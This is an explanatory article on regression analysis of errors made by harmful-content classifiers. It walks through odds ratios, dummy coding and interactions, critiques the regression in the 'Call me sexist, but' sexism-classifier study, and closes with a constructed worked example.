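# Regression analysis of errors in harmful-content classifiers: message content, phrasing, dataset origin and annotator agreement

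## Classifier errors as the outcome of a regression

A harmful-content classifier is a program that labels messages, for example as sexist or not sexist, or toxic or not toxic. Platforms use these programs to remove posts or pass them to a human reviewer. Researchers use them to measure abuse in large collections of text, and AI developers use them to filter training data and check what their chatbots write. Every classifier makes mistakes, and it usually makes them more often on some kinds of messages than on others. An error regression is a statistical model whose outcome is whether the classifier labeled a message correctly. Its predictors are the message's content, its phrasing, the dataset it came from and how many annotators agreed on its label.

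For most of the past decade the best-known classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The user turns the score into a label by choosing a threshold. At 0.7, for example, every text that scores higher counts as toxic. A lower threshold catches more toxic texts but also flags more harmless ones, so any list of Perspective's errors applies to only one threshold. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that researchers mostly picked the threshold study by study, without documenting the choice. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after December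 31, 2026.

Other classifiers already do much of this work. Some are fine-tuned encoders, which are small language models, such as BERT, that developers train further on labelled messages. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of them whose smallest member typically answers in under 10 milliseconds. Prompted large language models need no such training. The user supplies a definition of, say, sexism and asks whether a comment meets it. Meta reportedly plans to hand more than 90% of its review of some content formats to AI, mainly its own large language models, by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). Dedicated safety filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, are mostly large language models fine-tuned to judge safety and little else. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them. Some companies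 use several kinds of classifier in sequence. At the delivery company DoorDash, fast internal models handle the obvious chat messages and a large language model scores the rest (Pereira, *SafeChat*, 2026).

An error regression needs nothing from inside any of these systems. It needs the labels they return, and something to check them against.

### Reference labels and the two kinds of error

A classifier makes an error when its output differs from the reference label. Usually several people, often crowdworkers paid a few cents per message, label each message separately, and the majority label becomes the reference. *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020), the sexism study that set out this kind of regression, used five crowdworkers per message and counted a message as sexist if at least three of them labeled it that way.

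Under majority voting, a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected three judgements on each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, and they point out that a classifier is counted as wrong when its output matches the outvoted annotator's judgement. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, similarly object to majority voting because some messages have more than one valid reading. A misclassification is therefore only a difference between the classifier's output and the reference label, and the error may be in the label.

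A false positive is a message that the classifier labels harmful but whose reference label is harmless, and a false negative is the reverse. *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM* (2026) reports that a hate speech classifier correctly labelled 919 hateful and 1,282 harmless Indonesian tweets, with 233 false positives and 192 false negatives.

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs, here 2,201 of 2,626, or 83.8%. It flatters a classifier when harm is rare: if 2% of messages are harmful, a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate. For this reason most papers report F1, which ignores the harmless messages that the classifier correctly passed:

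F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the harmful Indonesian tweets, F1 is 1,838 / 2,263, or 0.81. F1 is also the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. Swapping the two classes gives an F1 of 0.86 for the harmless tweets. The macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.835.

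### What an overall score leaves out

If the Indonesian classifier's 425 errors had been 25 false positives and 400 false negatives, it would have missed more than a third of the hateful tweets with the same accuracy. F1 would have dropped to 0.77, but an F1 score doesn't show which kind of error is more common or which messages tend to cause it.

Real classifiers with similar overall scores can make different kinds of errors. On their combined test set, Bazaid and Zubiaga measured a macro-F1 of 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a prompted model from OpenAI, and 0.771 for AraBERT, a fine-tuned Arabic encoder. False positives made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the test set, against 42–58% for the encoders. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice about modest dress, which the annotators had mostly accepted as advice, while the encoders tended to miss sexist prescriptions about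 women's roles. For a moderator choosing between the two, these differences matter more than the 0.028 gap in macro-F1.

The spread can be even wider within a single classifier. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab, reached an average F1 of 48%, and counted errors by the social group that a post mentioned. The false-positive ratio was 0.03 for "Buddhist" and 1.00 for "bisexual". Meta's systems may have similarly uneven errors that an average doesn't show. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company's statement that its newer AI systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans, and reports staff complaints that the systems mishandle nuance, particularly in languages other than English, which could both be true.

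Separate error rates for uncivil messages, civil messages and each dataset are misleading when these features occur together. In an invented example, two datasets contain 1,000 messages each. The classifier errs on 30% of dataset A and 10% of dataset B, and phrasing has no effect on its errors.

| | Uncivil messages | Civil messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 240 errors in 800 (30%) | 60 errors in 200 (30%) |
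| Dataset B | 20 errors in 200 (10%) | 80 errors in 800 (10%) |
| Both datasets | 260 errors in 1,000 (26%) | 140 errors in 1,000 (14%) |

In the bottom row, the error rate is nearly twice as high for uncivil messages as for civil ones because uncivil messages mostly come from the harder dataset. A regression that includes both incivility and dataset compares uncivil with civil messages within each dataset and shows no difference in error rate.

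In 2010 Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning examined which words two speech recognisers got wrong, and found more errors on improbable words and on words at the start of an utterance. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) notes in describing that work that short words are also more frequent, have more similar-sounding rivals and enter a child's vocabulary earlier. The effect of any one feature therefore cannot be measured by looking at that feature alone. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) modelled the accuracy of language models first with a separate regression for each feature and then with all the features in one regression. The effects were typically smaller in the joint regression, and some moved from one feature to another that tended to accompany it. Joint results still call for some caution, because if two features almost always occur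 together, the data contain few messages that could separate their effects, and a joint regression cannot make up for that.

### The data table

The regression works from a table with one row per prediction. The rows below are invented.

| Message | Reference label | Classifier's label | Correct | Content | Phrasing | Dataset | Annotators agreeing (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls are hopeless at maths | sexist | sexist | 1 | stereotype | civil | A | 5 |
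| It is only fair that men earn more | sexist | not sexist | 0 | endorsement of inequality | civil | A | 3 |
| That referee is a damn idiot | not sexist | sexist | 0 | not sexist | uncivil, not sexist | B | 5 |
| My sister starts her new job on Monday | not sexist | not sexist | 1 | not sexist | civil | B | 5 |
| Shut up, you silly cow | sexist | sexist | 1 | not sexist | uncivil and sexist | B | 4 |

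The second row is a false negative and the third a false positive. The last message expresses no sexist opinion but is sexist because of its wording, so content and phrasing need separate columns. Agreement ranges from 3 to 5 because a majority of five annotators is at least three.

If two classifiers label the same message, that message fills two rows, with an extra column for the classifier. These repeated rows are not independent evidence, and the fitting has to allow for that. After a silent update, predictions listed under one classifier's name can also come from two different classifiers. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's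 scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still build a table like this one after the service has closed, using the snippets that have reference labels.

### The formula and its vocabulary

Let p be the probability that the classifier makes an error on a message. Logistic regression models it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

where each x is a column of the table in numerical form, each b is a coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. Fitting means finding the coefficients that make the observed pattern of right and wrong outputs as probable as possible. The left-hand side looks roundabout, but it has a purpose. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a plain sum of terms can take any value; the logarithm of the odds can take any value as well.

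The odds of an error are the chance of an error, p, divided by the chance of no error, or p / (1 − p). An error rate of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and an error rate of 10% gives odds of about 0.11.

The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so here it is 0.25 / 0.11, or 2.25 (before rounding). The corresponding coefficient is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81, and exponentiating the coefficient recovers the odds ratio. The error rate only doubled, from 10% to 20%. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference, and more so as errors become more common. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), where language models coded descriptions of rituals, the odds of correct detection were 90% lower for features with several possible values than for yes-or-no features (an odds ratio of 0.10). If the models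 had detected 80% of the yes-or-no features (odds of 4), the ratio would imply odds of 0.4 for the others, or a detection rate of 29%, which is a severe drop but smaller than 90%.

Dummy coding turns a categorical variable into columns of zeros and ones. Phrasing has three categories, so it needs two columns: "uncivil, not sexist" is (1, 0), "uncivil and sexist" is (0, 1), and civil is (0, 0). Civil has no column because it is the reference category, so each coefficient compares one of the uncivil categories with civil phrasing. If the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.9, the difference between the two uncivil categories is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, an odds ratio of about 1.65.

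The choice of reference category changes a regression's coefficients but not its predictions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, made the same decision as human moderators on disputed Reddit comments. Its table uses removals as the reference category and gives approvals a coefficient of −0.16, while its text describes the same result as a coefficient of 0.16 in favour of removals. The odds ratio is 0.85 for approvals relative to removals and 1.17 for removals relative to approvals.

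Annotator agreement can enter the regression as a number, which assumes that each additional agreeing annotator multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor. A coefficient of −0.5 per annotator, for example, would multiply the odds by 0.61 from three agreeing annotators to four, and by 0.61 again from four to five. But the first step might matter more than the second. Dummy coding the three levels lets the two steps differ, but requires one more coefficient.

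An interaction term lets the effect of one predictor depend on another. It is the product of two columns, with a coefficient of its own:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x1x2

Suppose x1 marks uncivil messages and x2 marks predictions from a retrained version of the classifier. If b1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 3 and b3 to one of 0.5, incivility triples the odds of an error for the original version and multiplies them by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the retrained one. Here b1 describes the original version alone, and a reader who takes it for the general effect of incivility will be wrong. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) adds such terms in a second step, after a first model in which each linguistic feature has only an effect of its own. (It uses ordinary least squares, the straight-line form of regression, but the product term works in the same way.)

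### Correct or wrong as the outcome

Papers differ over which outcome they code as 1. *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark for recognising speech that switches between languages, models the chance of an error. Samory and colleagues model the chance of a correct prediction, and Alipour and colleagues model the chance of a match with the moderator. Switching from modelling errors to modelling correct outputs reverses the sign of every coefficient, including the intercept b0, and turns every odds ratio into its reciprocal, so 2.25 for an error becomes 0.44 for a correct output. The fitted model is otherwise identical. Anyone comparing coefficients across papers therefore has to check which outcome each paper models.

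Either coding pools false positives with false negatives, even though a feature can make one more likely and the other less likely. The study of ritual descriptions separated them by fitting one model to features that were present and another to features that were absent. Features with several possible values were much harder to detect when present (the odds ratio of 0.10 above) but easier to reject correctly when absent (odds ratio 3.99). A single regression on all the outputs would have averaged these effects into an estimate that described neither. An analyst can fit separate regressions to harmful and harmless messages, or keep one regression and add the reference label as a predictor that interacts with the others. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* used a variant of the first approach, fitting separate Poisson regressions, which suit counts, to the numbers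 of false positives and false negatives per social group.

The regression also needs enough examples of both errors and correct outputs. In *CoSE-E*, the speech recogniser Whisper made at least one error in 96–97% of utterances for two language pairs, which left too few error-free utterances to estimate any effect reliably. A very accurate harmful-content classifier would cause the opposite problem by making too few errors.

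### Logistic regression as the classifier itself

Logistic regression is also a common way to build a classifier. In that role, its outcome is the harmful label and its predictors come from the text. Bazaid and Zubiaga include one as a baseline, with a macro-F1 of 0.702; its inputs are word counts that give rarer words more weight (TF-IDF). *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a sentence, and reaches 94% accuracy on its test set. In a word-based classifier, a large positive coefficient means that a word makes the harmful label more likely. In an error regression, it means that the classifier makes more mistakes on a kind of message, or fewer if the outcome is coded as a correct classification. Samory and colleagues use logistic regression in the same paper both as one of the sexism classifiers they compare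 and to analyse the errors of another, a fine-tuned BERT.

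## A regression on the errors of a sexism classifier

Samory and four colleagues at GESIS, a German social science institute, posted their study of sexism classifiers in 2020 and published it in May 2021 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. They tested classifiers from the years when BERT was the strongest option, so the error patterns they found may not hold for today's prompted language models.

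Earlier datasets each covered one aspect of sexism, such as misogyny or hate speech, with its own definition. A classifier that scored well on one dataset might have learned that dataset's quirks and little about sexism in general. Samory and colleagues therefore had annotators describe messages from several datasets using a single codebook, then used these descriptions to predict their best classifier's errors.

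### Rating content and phrasing separately

The codebook comes from psychological scales, which measure sexist attitudes with lists of statements that a person agrees or disagrees with. Samory and colleagues collected 941 such statements. They dropped duplicates, statements that depended on a particular country, religion or gender of the reader, and some others. They kept 764, of which 536 are sexist and 228 express the opposite view. A close reading of seven of the scales gave them four content categories.

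| Content category | What the message expresses | Example (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral expectations | How women or men ought to behave | Girls should not commentate on football |
| Stereotypes and comparisons | What women or men are supposedly like | Men make better leaders |
| Endorsements of inequality | Inequality exists and is justified | Employers should prefer men for many jobs |
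| Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism | Women already have equality, or feminism is wrong | Women who ask for equality really want special favors |

When the researchers tried these categories on tweets, they found that some tweets were sexist only because of their wording. Psychological scales miss this kind of sexism because psychologists write the scales' statements in neutral language. The codebook therefore has phrasing categories too. "Uncivil and sexist" covers attacks on people because of their sex or gender, "uncivil but not sexist" covers all other insults, and the remaining messages are civil. The two uncivil categories can be hard to tell apart. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) turned the same distinction between content and phrasing into instructions for ChatGPT and another language model. It gives the example of an obscene insult to someone called Jane, which counts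 as non-sexist because the speaker's hostility may have nothing to do with Jane's gender.

Five crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated each message. All were in the United States, and each had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%. They also had to label at least four of five test sentences correctly. Fröhling (2025), in *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, adds that workers could take this test only once and that it was meant to exclude people with overly subjective notions of sexism. The annotators had thus already shown that they could apply the codebook, and a random group of Twitter users would probably have disagreed more.

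Each annotator chose one content category and one phrasing category. A message counted as sexist if at least three of the five annotators found its content or its phrasing sexist.

Samory and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 means everyone agreed, and random choices would produce a kappa of 0. Kappa was 0.62 for content and 0.82 for phrasing. The paper does not state k. If k is 2 (sexist or not sexist), pairs of annotators agreed 81% of the time about content and 91% about phrasing.

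The figure for phrasing is higher partly because uncivil messages are rare. GESIS's *Fine tuning BERT for text classification tasks* (2025) tabulates the released data, in which one phrasing code is the most common choice for 5,278 of 5,650 texts, or 93%. This is almost certainly the code for civil, since most messages are civil. Annotators who choose "civil" for nearly every text will agree on nearly all of them. Randolph's kappa does not correct for this, because it sets chance agreement at 1/k for k possible answers, however often each is chosen. A kappa of 0.82 is therefore a poor guide to how well the annotators agreed on the other 372 texts.

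The scale statements allow a check on the annotators, because the psychologists who wrote them had already decided which ones were sexist. The annotators' majority label matched the psychologists' label in 743 of 764 cases (97%). (Fröhling's documentation of the dataset gives 86% for what appears to be the same check, without explaining the difference.) Most of the 21 mismatches involved sexism against men or benevolent sexism, which is well-meaning but treats women as weak or in need of protection. GESIS's *The “Call Me Sexist But” Dataset* (2021) gives the example of praising women's sensitive nature, which implies that women need special care. Even though the annotators were trained, their majority label was least reliable on some of the subtler messages.

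### Five sources and their edited messages

The messages came from five sources, and the annotators rated a sample from each.

| Source | Contents | Texts | Rated | Sexist by majority | Minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| benevolent | Tweets that earlier researchers collected as benevolent sexism | 678 | 678 | 183 | 396 |
| hostile | Tweets that earlier researchers labeled sexist | 2,866 | 678 | 278 | 567 |
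| other | Tweets that earlier researchers labeled neither sexist nor racist | 7,960 | 678 | 8 | 21 |
| callme | Tweets containing "call me sexist, but" | 3,826 | 1,280 | 773 | 1,134 |
| scales | Statements from psychological scales | 764 | 764 | 536 | 129 |

Under the new codebook, most of the rated tweets in the benevolent and hostile sources were not sexist. The callme source was new. In a pilot, annotators took "call me sexist, but" as a disclaimer and assumed that something sexist would follow, so the researchers deleted the phrase before the real ratings.

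The last column gives the number of minimal edits. The researchers paid crowdworkers 20 cents per edit to make sexist messages non-sexist, changing as little as possible while keeping them coherent. For example, "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Annotators then rated the edited messages as they had the originals, and the researchers discarded any that still counted as sexist. This left 2,247 edits of 1,303 messages.

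The edits are supposed to remove shortcuts. In ordinary data, sexist messages are mostly about women and non-sexist messages can be about anything, so a classifier can do well by reacting to the topic. GESIS's tutorial illustrates this by accident. It trains DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 160 texts from the dataset, and the resulting classifier labels a neutral description of International Women's Day as sexist. The two sentences about smart and tall men have the same topic and tone, so a classifier can't use either to tell them apart. GESIS's official data record lists topic and civility as the features the edits should help control for.

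For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask anyone to turn harmless messages into sexist ones. Every edited message is therefore non-sexist, which causes a problem in the regression.

### The classifiers

Samory and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier: a logistic regression on single words, a convolutional neural network and a fine-tuned BERT. They also tested two simple baselines: a rule that flags every message with a gendered word, and Perspective's toxicity score with the threshold that worked best on the training data. The toxicity score did worst on all the Twitter data, behind even the gendered-word rule.

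Perspective's failure shows why phrasing and dataset should be analysed together. Within the benevolent source, sexist tweets had higher toxicity scores than non-sexist ones, but they had lower scores than the non-sexist tweets in the hostile source, many of which were insults. A threshold low enough to catch the sexist tweets in the benevolent source would therefore flag many non-sexist tweets in the hostile one. The researchers concluded that toxicity scores might capture sexist phrasing but not sexist content.

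They trained each kind of classifier with and without edited messages. The training data always had equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist messages. In the version with edits, edited messages replaced half of the non-sexist ones and so made up a quarter of the training data. Both versions were the same size, so any improvement came from changing the data rather than adding more.

Classifiers trained without edited messages did poorly on them. The word-based logistic regression, trained on the benevolent, hostile and other sources, had an F1 of around 90% on ordinary test messages from those sources and below 70% on the edited test set. Classifiers trained with edits did better on the edited test set and slightly better on ordinary test messages, although the latter difference was within the margin of error. Training with edits also changed which words most influenced the predictions. Without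 edits, one of these words was "Kat", the name of a female TV host whom many tweets in the data attack, often without any sexism. With edits, more general words such as "people" and "kid" pointed towards the non-sexist label.

The best classifier on average was BERT trained with edits on a mixture of all five sources, although its F1 on the scale statements was only 0.63. The error regression compares this classifier with a BERT trained on the same mixture without edits. The researchers randomly split the messages five times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and collected both classifiers' predictions on the test messages.

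### The regression formula

The formula, in the notation of common statistics software, is:

correctPrediction ~ adversarialModel * (sexist + content + phrasing + dataset + adversarial + agreement)

The outcome is to the left of the tilde and the predictors are to the right. In the paper, "adversarial" means edited messages. The printed formula ends with an error term, ε, as in a linear regression, but a logistic regression has no separate error term.

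| Term | Meaning | Coding | Reference category |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctPrediction | Whether BERT's label matched the reference label | 1 if it did, 0 if not | (outcome) |
| adversarialModel | Whether BERT's training data included edits | 0 or 1 | BERT trained without edits |
| sexist | The reference label | 0 or 1 | Not sexist |
| content | The content category | Dummy columns | Not sexist |
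| phrasing | The phrasing category | Dummy columns | "Nonsexist", presumably civil |
| dataset | The source of the message | Dummy columns | callme |
| adversarial | Whether the message is a minimal edit | 0 or 1 | Original message |
| agreement | How many annotators chose the majority label | Ordinal | Depends on the coding |

The paper gives the reference category for phrasing as "nonsexist", but two of the three phrasing categories are non-sexist. The reference category is more likely to be civil phrasing, because the paper reports a result about messages that are uncivil but not sexist, and it could not have isolated those messages if they were part of the reference category.

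The asterisk gives every predictor in the brackets an interaction with adversarialModel. If M is 1 for the BERT trained with edits and 0 for the other, and x1, x2 and so on are the columns for the predictors in the brackets, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + bM·M + (b1x1 + b2x2 + …) + M·(c1x1 + c2x2 + …)

where p is the probability of a correct prediction. Each b describes the BERT trained without edits, and b + c describes the one trained with them.

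This is a large model for the amount of data. The codebook's four content categories need four columns, phrasing needs two, dataset needs four, and the sexist, adversarial and agreement terms need one each, if agreement enters as a number. These 13 columns, their 13 interactions with adversarialModel, adversarialModel itself and the intercept give the regression 28 coefficients to estimate.

### Findings on agreement, content and phrasing

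The more annotators agreed on a label, the more often BERT got it right. The regression also includes content, phrasing and source, so this pattern is not explained by one source alone having both more disputes and more errors. Samory and colleagues conclude that messages that are ambiguous for people are also hard for classifiers. But narrowly decided labels are also more likely to be wrong, in which case a correct prediction counts as an error, and the agreement coefficient cannot separate the two explanations.

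BERT also made more errors on messages that endorse inequality and on messages from the benevolent source. Messages that endorse inequality are sexist by definition, so the errors on them are false negatives. The benevolent source contains both sexist and non-sexist messages, so its coefficient combines false negatives and false positives.

The researchers suggest that both results occur because sexist messages with a positive tone are difficult to recognize. This is plausible for the benevolent source, but less so for endorsements of inequality. One of the codebook's examples of an endorsement is a tweet complaining that "the whole equality thing is getting out of hand", which isn't positive in tone. The regression doesn't include sentiment as a variable, so it can't test this explanation.

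Endorsements of inequality may have been harder for BERT than stereotypes because its training data contained too few of them. The GESIS tutorial counts texts by their most common content rating, which it gives as a numerical code. If the codes follow the order of the codebook, there are 876 stereotypes, 625 behavioral expectations, 173 endorsements of inequality and 78 denials of inequality. If rarity was the cause, denials should have been harder still. The researchers do not report this, but 78 texts may have been too few for a clear result either way.

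Training with edits helped BERT on edited test messages, as one would expect. The more interesting result concerns uncivil messages. Both versions of BERT found it difficult to distinguish sexist abuse from other abuse, and the version trained with edits did it better. If it had merely become more reluctant to flag uncivil messages, it would have gained accuracy on ordinary insults and lost accuracy on sexist ones. To rule this out, a reader would need the interaction coefficients for both uncivil categories, and the paper gives neither. (*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, from 2022, later examined whether such training causes false positives on harmless messages that mention women or minorities.)

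The paper reports the direction of these findings in words, but gives no coefficients, standard errors or number of predictions in the regression. A reader can't tell whether one more agreeing annotator matters more or less than an endorsement of inequality, or how much of the difference between the two versions of BERT could be due to chance.

The published materials don't readily fill this gap. The code repository from Samory and colleagues has a script for training the classifiers and a notebook for producing the paper's tables and figures, but its README contains no regression results. The dataset, which is free after registration, includes each annotator's ratings, the source of each message and a link from each edit to its original, which are enough to rebuild the predictors. The documented fields do not include BERT's predictions, so refitting the regression from the data requires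 training both versions of BERT again, and new random splits would give somewhat different coefficients.

Birkenmaier's *ValiText*, a framework for checking whether a text classifier measures what it is supposed to measure, uses the study as its worked example. Birkenmaier counts the regression as structural evidence, which comes from examining a model and its output. The accompanying GESIS checklist records that the study analysed errors by group, but marks the reading of individual misclassified messages as "not provided". Reading the endorsements of inequality that BERT missed could have shown whether they were subtle, unlike anything in the training data, or doubtful cases of sexism.

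### Predictors that overlap

Some of the coefficients would be hard to interpret even with exact figures, because several predictors contain nearly the same information.

The clearest case is the sexist label. By the codebook's rule, a message is sexist if its content or its phrasing is sexist, so anyone who knows the content and phrasing categories can nearly always work out the label. Consider a civil message that endorses inequality. Leaving aside its source and the level of agreement, its log-odds of a correct prediction by the BERT trained without edits are

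b0 + b(sexist) + b(endorsement)

The last two coefficients always occur together. If b(sexist) rises by 1 and the coefficients for all four content categories fall by 1, the predictions for this message and every other message that is sexist only in its content stay the same. The same is true of messages that are sexist only in their phrasing, with the coefficient for "uncivil and sexist" in place of the content coefficients.

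Messages that are sexist in both ways break the tie, because they have b(sexist) once but a content coefficient and a phrasing coefficient as well. Let L stand for the log-odds of a correct prediction in a group of messages. The four groups together give

b(sexist) = L(sexist content only) + L(sexist phrasing only) − L(both) − L(neither)

This coefficient is zero when the effects of sexist content and sexist phrasing simply add up in messages that have both, and nonzero when they don't. It doesn't compare sexist with non-sexist messages, although one would expect it to. Very few messages are available to estimate it, since the two uncivil groups in the released data have only 223 and 149 texts.

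Split votes could complicate the coefficient further. Suppose one annotator sees a stereotype in a message, another a behavioral expectation and a third an endorsement of inequality, while the other two see nothing sexist. The message counts as sexist because three of five annotators find its content sexist, but the most common single answer is "not sexist", with two votes. If the researchers assigned content categories by the most common answer, as the GESIS tutorial does, this message would be labeled sexist in one column and not sexist in another. The sexist coefficient would then depend partly on an unusual group of contested messages. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled such cases.

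These problems do not affect comparisons between two content categories when both messages carry the sexist label. The difference between an endorsement and a stereotype is b(endorsement) − b(stereotype), because b(sexist) applies to both and cancels. The finding that endorsements are difficult is therefore safest when read as a comparison with other sexist content. Comparing endorsements with non-sexist messages would require the sum of b(sexist) and b(endorsement).

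The indicator for edited messages may overlap with the sexist label completely. According to a footnote, the regression uses the edited test set, and the paper's description of the experimental setup has edited messages replacing the entire non-sexist class in that set. Every non-sexist test message would then be an edit and every sexist one an original. With S for sexist and A for edited, S would always equal 1 − A, and the two terms would collapse into one:

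b(sexist)·S + b(adversarial)·A = b(sexist) + [b(adversarial) − b(sexist)]·A

More data could not then separate the two coefficients, because being better at edited messages would be the same as being better at non-sexist messages. A version of BERT that flagged fewer messages of every kind would appear to have learned from the edits. A separate check in the paper counts against this explanation, since the classifiers trained with edits also found 1–10% more of the original sexist messages, depending on the dataset.

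Complete replacement would also affect the other findings. All the uncivil test messages without sexism would be edits of sexist messages rather than ordinary insults from Twitter. The "other" source, which supplied 7,960 of the original texts, would shrink to its 8 sexist messages and their 21 edits, too few to estimate a useful coefficient.

According to the paper's results section, however, edited messages replace only half of the non-sexist messages, apparently in both the training and the test sets. If so, the regression includes non-sexist originals and can estimate the sexist and adversarial coefficients separately, although the sexist label still overlaps with the content and phrasing categories. If edited messages instead replace all the non-sexist messages, the regression cannot distinguish an effect of editing from an effect of the non-sexist label. The footnote's reason for choosing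 this test set, that it has the greatest variety of messages, fits the results section's description better, but the repository's README doesn't confirm either description.

The number of predictions also overstates how much independent data there is. With five random splits and 30% of messages in each test set, a message is tested 1.5 times on average, and both versions of BERT classify it each time, which gives about three rows per message. The five sources contain 1,778 sexist messages, so a test set with equal classes can hold at most about 1,070 messages. Five such sets and two classifiers would yield up to 10,700 rows from roughly 3,600 different messages, some of which are edits of the same original and share most of their words. The paper mentions none of the standard remedies for repeated rows and overlapping predictors. If the researchers treated every row as independent, their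 standard errors were too small, and some of the differences they report may be less certain than they appear.

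## Fitting and reading the regression: a worked example

Samory and colleagues published a formula without coefficients, so this example uses constructed data to show how to read a fitted error regression. Misreadings are easy to spot in constructed data because the correct answer is known in advance.

In this hypothetical example, a classifier has labeled 400 sexist messages, of which 200 are civil and 200 are uncivil. All the messages are sexist, so every error is a false negative. Annotator agreement is high if at least four of five annotators chose the majority label, and low if only three did.

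| | High agreement | Low agreement | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 16 errors in 160 (10%) | 16 errors in 40 (40%) | 32 errors in 200 (16%) |
| Civil | 4 errors in 40 (10%) | 64 errors in 160 (40%) | 68 errors in 200 (34%) |

The classifier misses 34% of the civil messages and 16% of the uncivil ones. Within each agreement column, though, civil and uncivil messages have the same error rate. The overall rate is higher for civil messages because 80% of them are in the column with the higher error rate, compared with 20% of the uncivil ones.

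### Two regressions on the same messages

Let p be the probability of an error, and let *civil* be 1 for civil messages and 0 for uncivil ones. A regression with phrasing as its only predictor gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.658 + 0.995 × civil

Uncivil messages have 32 errors and 168 correct outputs, so their odds of error are 0.190. The intercept is the logarithm of these odds, −1.658. Civil messages have 68 errors and 132 correct outputs, so their odds of error are 0.515. Dividing 0.515 by 0.190 gives an odds ratio of 2.7, whose logarithm is 0.995.

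The result changes when the regression also has a column *low*, which is 1 for messages with low agreement:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.197 + 0 × civil + 1.792 × low

The intercept now describes uncivil messages with high agreement, which have one error for every nine correct outputs. Low agreement multiplies the odds of an error by 6 (the exponential of 1.792), which raises the error rate from 10% to 40%. Civil phrasing has a coefficient of 0 and therefore an odds ratio of 1. The equation reproduces all four error rates exactly. With real data, an equation without an interaction term would almost never do so.

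Each coefficient also has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one sample of messages to the next. For a simple comparison of two groups, the standard error is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

√(1/68 + 1/132 + 1/32 + 1/168) = 0.244

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the coefficient. For the odds ratio of 2.7, it runs from 1.7 to 4.4. In the second regression, the standard error for civil phrasing is 0.308, and the interval around the odds ratio of 1 runs from 0.55 to 1.8. So even with an estimated odds ratio of 1, data from 400 messages cannot rule out that civil phrasing raises the odds of an error by 80%. An analyst with real data should report "no clear difference" rather than "no difference".

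### Whether to hold agreement constant

Both odds ratios are correct. The odds ratio of 2.7 compares civil with uncivil messages regardless of annotator agreement, while the odds ratio of 1 compares those with the same level of agreement. Which one measures the effect of civil wording depends on why annotators disagree more about civil messages.

Civil wording may itself divide annotators. If some overlook sexism when nobody swears, votes on civil messages split, and a classifier trained on those votes learns an unreliable rule for civil sexism. Agreement would then be what epidemiologists call a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its outcome. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain that adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. If the whole effect passes through it, the adjusted estimate is exactly null.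 This would explain the table, where civil wording more than doubles the odds of an error before adjusting for agreement and has an estimated effect of zero afterwards.

Agreement may instead reflect something else, such as how vague the opinion is. Vague opinions divide annotators and are hard to classify however they are worded, and people may tend to express them politely. Adding insults to these messages would not help the classifier. In this case the 2.7 includes an effect of vagueness that is not due to wording, so adjusting for agreement is right, to the extent that agreement measures vagueness.

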